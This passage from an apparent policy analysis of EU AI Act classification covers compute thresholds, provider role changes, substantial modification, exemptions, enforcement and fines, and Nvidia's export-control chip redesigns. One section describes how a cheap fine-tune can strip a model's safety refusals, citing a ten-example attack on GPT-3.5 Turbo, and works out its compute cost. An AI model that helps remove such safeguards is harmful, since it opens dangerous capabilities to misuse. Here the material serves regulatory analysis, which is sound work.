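Raising the threshold would be simpler, and the Commission can do it without a new law. Experts and EU governments have urged an update, according to Bertuzzi, but by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to one, and it was still reviewing the threshold in May. Many models would eventually exceed a higher threshold too. Kumar and Manning expect 45 to 148 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, using a different method, projects about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

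The number of new models covered each year would stay much steadier if the threshold moved with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run would apply to 14 to 16 new models in a typical year. But a developer planning a model would then need to know how much compute its rivals are using, which they usually keep secret, so it could lose the certainty that a fixed threshold gives about whether the rule will apply.

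Whether to raise the threshold depends on which risk the tier is meant to address. The Act's definition favours raising it, because it compares a model with the most advanced ones, and a model trained with 10^25 FLOP is no longer among them. But a model that can help somebody build a weapon can still do so when it is only the 150th best in the world, and better training methods make new models trained with 10^25 FLOP more capable each year. If the tier is meant to address that kind of danger, the threshold should stay where it is, or even fall.

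Capability tests would more directly measure what the law is meant to regulate, but they can understate what a model can do. Epoch AI and its Google DeepMind co-authors suggest using compute to pick out the models that deserve scrutiny and tests to judge them. Such a system would regulate Google, so its staff aren't neutral about how it works. The suggestion is still sensible, and it resembles what the Act already allows, since the Commission can add benchmarks to the compute threshold and can designate smaller models.

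## When a system or model changes category

A CV screener's category can change after release if its maker changes the product, someone uses it for a new purpose, or lawmakers change the rule. A change in the product or its use can also make a different company responsible for the screener.

### When a customer becomes the provider

Article 25(1) of the AI Act applies to deployers, resellers, importers and other companies that take up a system somebody else has put on the market. The European Commission's draft guidelines list three ways in which such a company can take on the provider's duties:

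- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It gives a system that wasn't high-risk a new intended purpose that makes it high-risk.

Only a new purpose changes a system's category. Rebranding or substantially modifying a high-risk system moves the duties for it to another company. For example, a recruitment agency that sells a vendor's CV-ranking tool under its own brand becomes the provider, even if it has never seen the code. The two companies can divide the duties differently by contract.

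The original provider then stops being the provider of that specific system. It must still give the new provider technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The Digital Omnibus, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, spelled out this list and made breaches punishable by a fine. But the duty to help doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Most makers of general assistants will presumably specify this.

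### An employer turns a chatbot into a CV screener

Suppose a retailer licenses a general chatbot and writes a small program that sends it a job description and a batch of CVs and gets back a ranked shortlist. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) discusses nearly the same case and concludes that the company building the tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The company has given the chatbot a purpose that the Act lists as high-risk, without changing the chatbot itself.

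That conclusion holds only if the chatbot wasn't high-risk already. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a chatbot sold for every task is high-risk from the start if its maker doesn't exclude high-risk uses. The chatbot's vendor would then already be the provider of a high-risk system, and the retailer could argue that it is only a deployer. So the retailer should read the vendor's terms and advertising first. If they consistently exclude hiring, the duties fall as follows:

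| Company | Role | What it owes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the underlying model | Provider of a general-purpose model | The same duties for the model as before |
| Chatbot vendor | No longer the provider of this system | Help for the retailer, unless it has ruled out high-risk uses |
| Retailer | Provider and deployer of a high-risk system | Risk management, technical documentation, a conformity assessment and registration, plus a deployer's duties, such as human oversight |

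The retailer must document a system whose inner workings it can't see, and the vendor probably doesn't have to help, because it ruled out use in hiring. The retailer could turn to Article 25(4), which requires a written agreement on information and assistance between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies supplying its parts. The exception for vendors that rule out high-risk uses appears only in Article 25(2), so the retailer could argue that it doesn't apply to this requirement. The vendor would reply that it never agreed to supply a hiring tool, and the text doesn't settle the argument. Most retailers would do better to buy a product made for recruitment.

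Informal use is harder to classify. Recruiters may rank applicants by hand but ask a general assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' degrees. Teachers may grade by hand against sample solutions that a chatbot wrote. Schnurr finds it unclear whether either use makes the employer or the university a provider, and warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary customers into providers. The paper belongs to a series that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, and Microsoft sells such an assistant. The objection is still sound, because it would be impractical to require a conformity assessment when an employee pastes two CVs into an assistant.

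The employer's conduct is probably the best guide to whether it has adopted a hiring purpose. A standard prompt for ranking applicants, a written instruction to recruiters or a connection to the applicant database would show that it has. An employer that knows its recruiters paste every CV into the system and says nothing has a weaker defence than one that forbids the practice.

### Which changes are substantial

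Under Article 3(23), a substantial modification is a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. It must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The modified system counts as a new system and needs a new assessment. According to the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, a company doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that the change doesn't affect.

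In one of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys a tool that its vendor has assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The personnel department then also uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' video recordings. These changes are likely to be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider.

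How the rules treat smaller changes is unsettled. The retailer might use the tool for every job it advertises, retrain it on the last twelve months of applications, or lower the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings. The vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer one. Any of these changes could affect who gets an interview. The settings are probably the easiest case, because a vendor that lets customers adjust the cut-off should have foreseen that they would. Using the tool to select regional managers when it was assessed for selecting shop assistants looks more like a new purpose.

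Foreseen changes don't count as substantial modifications, so a provider gains by describing many of them in its first assessment. Article 43(4) allows this for systems that continue to learn after release, if the provider has determined the changes in advance and documented them. A plan might commit the provider to retrain every three months and withdraw any version whose accuracy for men or women falls below a stated level. An inspector can check whether the provider has kept to these commitments. An authority shouldn't accept a plan that says only that the provider "may improve the model", because that would cover almost any change.

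The definition of substantial modification also applies to only one system at a time. Schnurr describes a hospital where one tool estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. The maker of the first tool recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, and its estimates become more accurate for elderly patients. But the alarm tool's makers tested it on the old estimates, so it may now perform worse although nobody has changed it. Neither tool has necessarily undergone a substantial modification, so it isn't clear who should check how the two work together.

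### Agents that gain tools or permissions

Suppose a company sells an AI agent for sorting e-mail and says in all its materials that the agent must not be used for hiring. The company later adds a web browser and the ability to run code. A customer then connects the agent to its applicant database and tells it to "clear the recruitment inbox", and the agent starts rejecting applicants.

The customer's connection and instruction are the best evidence of a new purpose, so the customer is probably the provider under Article 25. That conclusion is weaker if the agent already had access to every company system and started screening applicants during a broader task. Schnurr considers Article 25 poorly suited to an agent whose purpose emerges from its own behaviour, because the provision assumes that somebody chose the purpose.

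New permissions can also raise an agent's risk without changing its category. An agent that may spend €50,000 instead of €50 can do far more damage, but paying suppliers isn't a listed use, so the agent stays outside the high-risk category. The test for substantial modification applies only to systems that are already high-risk, so it doesn't cover this change. If the agent is already high-risk, new tools, revised instructions or looser filters could affect its compliance and require a new assessment. Schnurr wants the Commission's guidance to list such changes.

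An agent can also change without an update, as it accumulates memories and adjusts to feedback. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace this drift. The conclusion is severe but logical, because a provider that can't tell how its agent's behaviour has changed can't show that the changes stayed within its assessment. The inventory of external actions that they recommend would also help, if the provider dates each version and records who granted each new permission.

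### The one-third rule for models

General-purpose models have a separate test. The European Commission's guidelines on these models (2025) treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

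Take a base model with 333 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. By the formula in the previous section, its training took about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold for a modification is

(3 × 10^25) ÷ 3 = 1 × 10^25 FLOP

A company that adds 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model and must notify the Commission, while one that adds 5 × 10^24 FLOP does not. If the company retrains the whole model without enlarging it, the number of parameters cancels out, and the company crosses the threshold if it uses more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. Here that would be 5 trillion tokens, far more than most companies use to adapt a model.

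The modifier may not know the original compute and may have no way to estimate it. The Commission then replaces it with the threshold for the model's tier:

| Original model | Threshold if its compute is unknown |
|---|---|
| Systemic-risk | A third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Other general-purpose | A third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

The company that added 5 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore become a provider if it couldn't find out how much compute was used to train the base model. The fallback threshold is set as if the original model had only just reached its tier, so it is usually lower than the threshold based on the real figure. A modifier near the threshold has a good reason to ask the original developer for that figure.

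A new provider's documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data need to cover only the modification. If the base model was in the systemic-risk tier, the new provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks.

The one-third rule leaves a gap just below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Suppose a company trains a base model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another company modifies it using 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.15 × 10^25, which would normally trigger the presumption of systemic risk. But the modification used only 28% of the original compute, so the second company doesn't count as a provider, and the first company's model stayed below the threshold. The same can happen with any base model between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could still argue that the model has changed significantly, or designate it as having systemic risk. The guidelines also don't specify whether to add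 up successive modifications by different companies.

Developers who modify their own models face a different rule. Everything a developer does to a model after the start of its large pre-training run belongs to the same model, however much the model changes. But the developer must keep counting compute after release and notify the Commission if the total crosses 10^25 FLOP.

### A cheap fine-tune that removes the safeguards

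Suppose somebody fine-tunes the 333-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples in which it obeys dangerous requests. At 500 tokens each, that makes 5 million tokens, and the training takes

6 × (333 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^6) ≈ 1 × 10^19 FLOP

This is a millionth of the threshold, and far fewer examples can be enough. In 2023, Qi and colleagues removed most of the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

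This fine-tune uses negligible compute. It may also add no new capability, since the model could already write the dangerous answers and had only learned to refuse. But the modified model is much more useful than the original to someone who wants those answers. The Commission's underlying test refers to a significant change in systemic risk, so an authority could argue that the person who removed the safeguards has become a provider. That argument might fail, because the Act ties systemic risk to a model's capabilities. The guidelines spell out exceptions in both directions for the 10^23 threshold, but none for the one-third rule.

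The Commission's reasoning suggests that the original developer is responsible instead. The Commission holds those who make large modifications responsible because the original developer couldn't reasonably foresee how these would change the systemic risk, which implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones. This works when customers fine-tune a model through the developer's service, where the developer can inspect the training data and shut down the resulting model. The developer of a downloadable model can account for the risk before release but can do little afterwards.

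The rule can also miss large gains in ability. Pistillo and Villalobos describe three model families whose test scores rose after fine-tuning with less than 10% of the original training compute. A company could also train another developer's model to reason, on the scale of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, and still use less than a third of the original model's training compute. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a fixed threshold for fine-tuning at 3 × 10^25 FLOP and $10 million. A copy with less fine-tuning would have counted as a derivative of the original, so it would at least have kept a legal link to its source.

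A behavioural test would address the safeguards more directly. Schnurr proposes one for high-risk systems, under which a modification would probably count if it significantly changes the system's outputs, such as by making it less accurate, less robust or more biased. Schnurr would add numerical thresholds where feasible. For models, this could mean giving the original and modified versions the same dangerous requests. If the original refuses 98% of them and the modified version refuses 3%, they are different models for safety purposes, regardless of how much compute the modification used.

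As with any capability test, a company can't know the result in advance. Someone also has to choose the tests and decide how large a change counts as significant. A regulator could keep the one-third rule for changes in capability and add a refusal test for companies that distribute modified models.

One of the Act's categories already depends on safeguards. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned the sale of systems that foreseeably generate sexual images of real people without their consent, if the systems lack adequate safety measures. Someone could move a lawful image generator into this prohibited category by removing those measures with a very small fine-tune and marketing the result.

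### Systems that are already on sale

Under Article 111(2), high-risk systems that predate a cut-off are largely exempt from the Act, apart from its bans, until their design changes significantly. The cut-off is 2 December 2027 for systems with a listed use and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

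The exemption covers a type of system rather than individual copies. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that if one unit was lawfully on the market before the cut-off, the provider can keep selling the same type and model without additional obligations, as long as the design stays the same.

Suppose two vendors make nearly identical CV-ranking tools. One delivers its tool to its first customer on 30 November 2027 and the other on 3 December. In 2031 the first vendor can still sell to new private employers without the high-risk duties, while the second has had to comply from the start. The exemption also covers employers that use the first vendor's tool. A vendor that expects a six-figure compliance bill therefore has a strong reason to release a basic version early and then avoid changes that would end the exemption.

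The fixed dates make this easy to plan. According to Cuatrecasas, the Commission had proposed making the start date depend on its own decision that standards and other compliance tools were available. Parliament and the Council preferred the certainty of fixed dates, which help honest companies prepare but also let any company time its release around them.

Vendors will argue about what counts as a significant change. Under recital 177 of the Act, the term means in substance the same as a substantial modification. But the definition of substantial modification compares a change with the initial conformity assessment, and a CV tool released in 2027 may never have had one. Recital 39 of the Omnibus is also unclear, because it says that the exemption lasts while the design "remains unchanged" and also that a *significant* change ends it. A vendor could try to stay exempt by splitting a large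 change into twenty small updates. An inspector should compare the current version with the one on sale at the cut-off, because comparing each update only with the one before would miss the total change.

The exemption can also discourage improvements. A vendor that finds its tool is unfair to older applicants might hesitate to rebuild it if the repair would trigger the high-risk duties. But few AI products can go unchanged for long. If a vendor rents its language model from another company and that company retires it, the vendor has to switch models, which might end the exemption. Vendors that run their own models can delay such changes longer.

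Developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have a separate compliance deadline of 2 August 2027. The European Commission applies this deadline to a model's whole lifecycle, so a developer can keep training an old model without losing the later deadline. A model from a new pre-training run has to comply when it reaches the market.

### When the rule changes

The Commission can change several category boundaries itself by delegated act. It can add uses to Annex III if they fall within the eight existing areas and are at least as risky as uses already listed. It can remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk if overall protection doesn't fall. It must review the list every year. It can also change the conditions for the Article 6(3) exemption, and raise or lower the 10^25 FLOP threshold or supplement it with benchmarks.

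Parliament or the Council can block any of these acts, as with the exemption, and can withdraw the powers. The powers run for five years from August 2024 and renew automatically unless either objects. The one-third rule and the 10^23 indicator are easier to change because they appear only in guidelines, which the Commission can rewrite on its own.

As of mid-2026, the Commission appears not to have used its powers over Annex III, the exemption or the compute threshold. Its draft guidelines of May 2026 describe the powers over Annex III and the exemption without mentioning any use of them, and the compute threshold was still under review that month.

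Parliament and the Council have made the main changes so far, narrowing the definition of a safety component and moving machinery to a separate regime. A manufacturer whose product left the high-risk category because of the narrower definition has done nothing to avoid the rules.

A future addition to Annex III could treat similar products very differently. Suppose the Commission adds a new use in 2029. A tool sold for that use since 2026 could claim the Article 111 exemption, because it reached the market before December 2027, and could stay exempt until its design changed. A tool released in 2028 would have to comply as soon as the change applied, unless the delegated act included its own transition period, even though its maker had no more warning than the older tool's maker.

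## Checking a classification and penalising a false one

When an authority finds an AI system in the wrong category, it has to work out whether the provider cheated or made a mistake. Mistakes are probably common, because people who apply the AI Act's categories in good faith often can't tell where a system belongs.

### How honest classifiers get stuck

In 2023, while the Act was still a draft, the German institute appliedAI reviewed 106 AI systems. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% low-risk, and couldn't decide about the remaining 40%. The true high-risk share could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. These figures are now out of date, since the final text and the Commission's draft guidelines would settle some of the unclear cases.

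Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied people working with the final text. They built a web tool that turns the Act's tests into a series of questions, with definitions and examples a click away. They gave it to 78 employees of one company with more than 100,000 staff. Eleven of them classified one of their own projects while the researchers watched, and the other 67 worked alone.

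Twenty-one of those 67 had trouble with particular questions. Nine of them named the question about whether EU product law covers the system and requires a third-party assessment. To answer it, an engineer has to know the scope of about 20 laws and when each one requires such an assessment.

The observed group also struggled with the term "safety component", which the AI Act and machinery law define differently. Someone who knows machinery law well can apply the wrong definition without noticing, and so report no difficulty. The study measured difficulty and confidence more than accuracy, so we can't tell from it how many of the 78 chose the right category.

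One error recurred in the observed sessions. When the tool asked whether a system was intended for a prohibited practice, several participants thought about how somebody might misuse the system. This error pushes a system towards a more strictly regulated category than it should be in, so not every honest mistake favours the provider.

Users rated access to an expert as the most helpful support, but only six of the 67 opened the expert's contact details. A company can't assume that confused staff will ask for help. The European Commission invites providers with doubts to ask its AI Act service desk or a national authority. Asking also gives an honest provider a dated record that it tried to get the classification right.

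### Language models as classifiers

A language model could do some of this work. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) built a test from 339 short descriptions of imaginary AI systems, each labelled prohibited, high-risk, limited risk or minimal risk. They tried it on one mid-sized Mistral model, which looked up passages of the Act before answering.

The model recognised 88% of the high-risk descriptions, about 76 out of 86. When it answered "high-risk", it was right 82% of the time. It did much worse on the minimal-risk descriptions, recognising only 29%. It labelled about 145 descriptions "limited risk", although only 84 belonged in that category.

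The test is easier than real classification because each description states the system's intended use, while a real classifier has to work it out from manuals, contracts and advertising that may contradict each other. A language model wrote each description to fit a category chosen in advance, and some are ambiguous. For example, one system manipulates social media content to influence voters, and could be either high-risk or prohibited.

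The poor result on the lighter tiers may be due in part to a flaw in the benchmark, which defines limited risk partly by Article 10 of the Act, even though the data rules in that article apply only to high-risk systems. Davvetas and colleagues call their trial a showcase rather than an actual evaluation, and say that legal experts still need to validate the work. Much stronger models are now available, so these scores are a poor guide to what the best ones can do.

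### Why errors in both directions matter

Imagine 1,000 AI systems, of which 100 are really high-risk. A check gives the right answer 90% of the time for each group.

| | Check says high-risk | Check says not high-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really high-risk | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Really not high-risk | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The check misses 10 high-risk systems and wrongly flags 90 ordinary ones. Half of the 180 systems it flags are therefore not high-risk, even though the check is 90% accurate. Ordinary systems outnumber high-risk ones nine to one, so a small error rate among them produces many false alarms.

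If each of the 10 missed systems ranks 20,000 job applicants a year, 200,000 people a year are ranked by software that nobody has applied the Act's requirements to. If each of the 90 wrongly flagged providers spends €400,000 on compliance, the high estimate for a small firm, they spend €36 million in total on duties the law doesn't impose on them. Some providers will drop the product instead of paying for compliance.

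A second reviewer can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. Suppose the second reviewer is also right 90% of the time and rechecks only the 180 flagged systems. The false alarms fall from 90 to 9, but the reviewer also clears 9 systems that really are high-risk, raising the number missed from 10 to 19. This assumes that the two reviewers make unrelated mistakes. If both misunderstand "safety component", the second review corrects fewer of the first reviewer's mistakes.

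An authority would want to inspect the 820 cleared systems. If it picked them at random, it would have to open about 82 files for every high-risk system it found. Deliberate misclassification would lower that number by putting more high-risk systems among the cleared ones, but an authority with a small staff would still need some clue about which files to open.

### The Article 80 procedure

Article 80 sets out what happens when an authority doubts a provider's claim to the Article 6(3) exemption. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, contains the full procedure:

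1. The national market surveillance authority needs "sufficient reason" to think that the exempt system is high-risk. It then evaluates the system against the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines.
2. If it finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to meet the high-risk requirements and can set a deadline.
3. If customers in other member states use the system too, the authority informs the Commission and the other member states. The provider must correct every affected system it has supplied in the EU.
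4. A provider that misses the deadline faces a fine. If it still doesn't correct the problem, the authority must restrict the system or take it off the national market. Other authorities and the Commission have three months to object.
5. If the authority establishes that the provider misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the requirements, the provider faces a fine for the misclassification itself.

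For example, a vendor registers a CV-matching tool as a "narrow procedural task". A rejected applicant complains, and the authority tests the tool and finds that it ranks people. The vendor then has to add the technical documentation, risk management and other safeguards that it skipped. If it does so on time and the authority can't show that the vendor meant to circumvent the rules, Article 80 doesn't provide for a fine.

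The authority can act without a complaint, because Article 80(8) lets it carry out "appropriate checks" using the register of exempt systems. But Article 80 covers only systems that a provider has classified under Article 6(3). If a provider claims that its tool isn't on the Annex III list at all, there is no exemption to evaluate. The authority would have to use its other powers, such as the procedure in Article 79 for systems that present a risk, or the one in Article 83 for missing paperwork. This gives providers another reason to argue that a system is not on the list rather than claim an exemption.

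Misclassification also deprives the people affected of one way to discover it. Article 86 gives them a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system. An applicant rejected by a supposedly exempt tool may get no explanation under that article, and so may never learn enough to make a useful complaint.

The duties for Annex III systems don't begin until December 2027, so there are no Article 80 decisions to learn from yet.

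### Proving the aim

The vendor of the CV-matching tool can plausibly say that it regarded matching as a kind of database search, and the Commission's draft examples don't clearly separate the two. A vague boundary makes it harder to prove that a provider misclassified its system on purpose.

The best evidence would be something the company wrote before the authority contacted it. For example, an early assessment might conclude that the tool is high-risk, and a second version a week later might reach the opposite conclusion about the same code. Or a manager might have written that calling the ranking a "search" would save the cost of an assessment. Employees are most likely to know about such documents, and the Act extends EU whistleblower protection to those who report infringements.

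Even a revealing e-mail can be ambiguous. A manager could write "How do we get out of the high-risk category?" before cynically relabelling the system or before lawfully removing its ranking feature. A company might also remove half of the feature and honestly but mistakenly believe that this is enough. It wanted to avoid the requirements and misclassified the system, but it didn't necessarily intend to break the rules. No court has decided whether "in order to circumvent" covers such a case.

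A provider can also protect itself by not looking for harm. Gasiola and colleagues point out that a company can keep its estimate of harm at zero by collecting little data. Finding no errors in 20 cases is weak evidence, because the true error rate could plausibly still be as high as about 14%. Finding none in 3,000 cases would lower that limit to about 0.1%. An authority should therefore ask how many cases lie behind any claim that a system has caused no problems.

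A false answer from the provider is easier to penalise, because the Act doesn't require proof of the provider's aim. A provider that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to an authority's request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover. A precise written question, such as "Does the software put applicants in any order?", is harder to evade than a general request to explain the classification.

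Fining every misclassification heavily would push honest providers into the wrong category, though it would be a simpler rule. Consider a provider that is 95% sure its product isn't high-risk. If authorities caught half of all errors and fined each one €15 million, the provider's expected fine would be 5% × 50% × €15 million, or €375,000. That would bring the provider close to paying for compliance that it almost certainly doesn't owe.

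It is debatable whether the Act already allows fines for honest errors. Article 99 provides for fines when a provider breaches its duties for high-risk systems, and treats intent and negligence as factors to consider. An authority could argue that a wrongly exempted system was always high-risk, so its provider breached those duties from the start. The provider would answer that this reading makes Article 80's separate rule on circumvention unnecessary.

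### When a fine is large enough

A provider that cares only about money will misclassify a product if the saving exceeds the expected fine. The fine deters it if

p > S ÷ F

where p is the chance that the provider ends up paying the fine, S is what it saves by misclassifying, and F is the size of the fine. If misclassifying saves €400,000, a fine of €15 million deters at a chance of about 2.7%. A fine of €1 million needs a chance of 40%.

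The formula leaves out the order to comply. A provider that gets caught may have to pay both the fine and the €400,000 it tried to save, so the chance of detection needed to deter it falls to S ÷ (F + S).

| Fine | Chance needed, counting only the fine | Chance needed if the provider must then comply too |
|---|---|---|
| €15 million | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| €1 million | 40% | 29% |
| €300,000 | No chance is high enough | 57% |

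The last row is a realistic maximum for a small company. For breaches of the high-risk duties, Article 99 caps fines at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, except that the lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies. For a firm with a turnover of €10 million, the cap is therefore €300,000, less than the amount it could save. The Digital Omnibus extended the lower cap to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger companies.

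The lower cap makes sense because a €15 million fine would destroy a firm of that size over one product. But small firms without an existing compliance system also have the most to gain from avoiding the high-risk category. The order to comply may deter them more than the fine, and the prospect of losing the product's sales while they fix it may deter them even more.

A company should also expect a fine below the maximum, because authorities have to consider the number of people affected, the financial benefit, the provider's cooperation and whether it reported the problem itself. An authority that wants to deter misclassification should at least estimate how much the provider saved by misclassifying its system and use that amount as the starting point for the fine.

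The chance in the formula has to be the chance that the authority both detects a false claim and proves its aim. If an authority examines one in 20 exempt systems during their time on the market, and can prove the aim in a quarter of the false claims it finds, the chance of a fine for circumvention is 1.25%. The expected cost of a €15 million fine is then €187,500, less than half the saving. The same fine would be enough if the authority could prove the aim every time.

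Nobody knows yet how likely a false classification is to be caught. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) cites a European Parliament briefing which found that only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single contact point for market surveillance by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025. A country that hasn't done so may still have inspectors, but the delay isn't a sign of readiness. New York's experience with its hiring law suggests that complaints alone may not make up for a lack of inspections.

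Some vendors will answer to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority. The office enforces the Act's rules for AI systems from the same provider as the underlying general-purpose model, according to the announcement reproduced in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It can inspect such a provider's premises, order the provider to keep documents, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the provider complies. For a company with annual sales of €365 million, that is up to €50,000 a day.

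The office must publish its decisions against these providers, including their names and any penalties. This should help with deterrence, because managers respond to how likely they think a fine is, and published cases give them evidence for judging that.

### Checking the category of a model

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider of a general-purpose model for infringing the rules "intentionally or negligently", so it doesn't have to prove that the provider aimed to circumvent them. A developer could be fined, for example, if it carelessly left discarded synthetic data out of its compute count and so failed to report a model above 10^25 FLOP. This stricter standard is easier to justify here than for a small software vendor, because anyone who trains a model of that size can afford to keep proper records.

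An investigation can start with a request for documents. If these aren't enough to assess compliance, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to demand access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. This can include every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and more. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

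The Commission may appoint outside experts for this work. When it judges their independence, it must consider shared ownership or staff, and any contracts with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. Before it imposes a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. In urgent cases it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings.

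An evaluation can show a model's capabilities, which would help the Commission decide whether to designate a model below the compute threshold. The office still needs the training records to check the compute count.

The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, under the title "Simple request for information". According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it expected providers by then to have checked the criteria for general-purpose and systemic-risk models, drafted their documentation and appointed a representative. The office also asked providers of systemic-risk models about their extra duties. Mätzler is a partner at Prighter, which represents AI providers in the EU, so he has seen the process from the companies' side.

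Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, described some of the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked some leading developers how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they respond to safety recommendations from outsiders. It also asked how they monitor a model's use after release. Some developers didn't get these questions because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

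More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal enquiries. The companies are in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The Commission didn't name them. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the requests are a preliminary step and don't mean the Commission suspects every recipient of an infringement.

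None of these accounts mentions a question about training compute. The office seems to have used the existing categories to decide who got the additional questions, so a provider that wrongly placed its model below the systemic-risk tier would presumably have received the shorter list. The office could easily ask every provider about its largest training run and how it counted the compute. A false answer could then lead to a fine even if the provider was only negligent.

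The office can't examine every answer in depth. Before its new powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on*. It has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models. These companies may notice problems early, because missing documentation makes their work harder.

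### Warning signs and the documents to request

A reviewer should ask first for documents that the provider wrote before the review began, since later ones may have been written mainly to defend the classification. Every sign in the table can have an innocent explanation, and the earlier documents should help confirm it or rule it out.

| Warning sign | Documents to request | Innocent explanation to check |
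|---|---|---|
| The contract excludes hiring, but a product video shows a recruiter at work | All versions of the advertising, sales scripts and demonstrations | The lawyers and the marketing team didn't compare notes |
| The provider calls the tool a search function, but it returns applicants in order | The product specification and the output of a test on 50 CVs | The order is alphabetical |
| The category became lighter while the code stayed the same | Dated drafts of the classification assessment, and the release notes | The Commission changed its guidelines |
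| The provider says the product is off the Annex III list, but sells it mainly to personnel departments | Customer contracts and the written reasons for the classification | Customers use it only to edit job advertisements |
| One vendor sells several small components and claims an exemption for each | A diagram of the data that passes between them | Customers use the components separately |
| The provider denies profiling, but the database has a field called "reliability" | A list of data fields, with the source of each value | The field describes suppliers' deliveries, not people |
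| Human reviewers approve almost everything | The approval log, with times and overrides, and the tool's tested error rate | The tool is almost always right |
| The provider reports no harm from the system | The monitoring plan and the number of cases examined | The product has only just gone on sale |
| An old system still claims the exemption for products that predate the rules | Proof of the first delivery, and every change since the cut-off date | The updates only fixed minor faults |
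| A model's estimated training compute is just below 10^25 FLOP | Chip-hours, measured utilisation and a list of synthetic-data runs | The developer had no budget for a longer run |
| Many employees use a model that the company describes as research only | Access logs that show which teams used it and for what | The teams were testing it |

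## Writing categories that are harder to game

The people who draft a rule can reduce what a company gains by choosing the wrong category, whereas inspections and fines come after the company has chosen. US export controls on AI chips show how hard this is, because Nvidia, the leading maker, has repeatedly designed chips to fit just under the limit.

### Nvidia's chips and the moving limit

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department cut off China's access to high-end AI chips such as Nvidia's A100, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The rule covered only chips that both scored at least 4,800 for processing power and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The A100 scores 312 × 16 = 4,992.

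Nvidia needed to get below only one of the two limits, so it kept the processing power and slowed the connection. It sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and, in the next generation, the H800.

| Chip | Processing score | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 |
| A800, for China | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | about 3,350 |
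| H800, for China | about 15,800 | 400 | about 3,350 |
| H20, for China | 2,368 | 900 | about 4,000 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | about 4,800 |

In October 2023 the department dropped the test for connection speed and added one for processing power per unit of chip area. This change put both Chinese versions over the limit. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368, below the 2,400 at which the new controls began for a chip of its density.

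The redefinition cut the score of the best Nvidia data-centre chip that China could buy without a licence by about 85%, which makes training a large model much slower. But the H20 has faster memory than the H100, and memory speed matters a great deal for running a trained model. The change also came a year late. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

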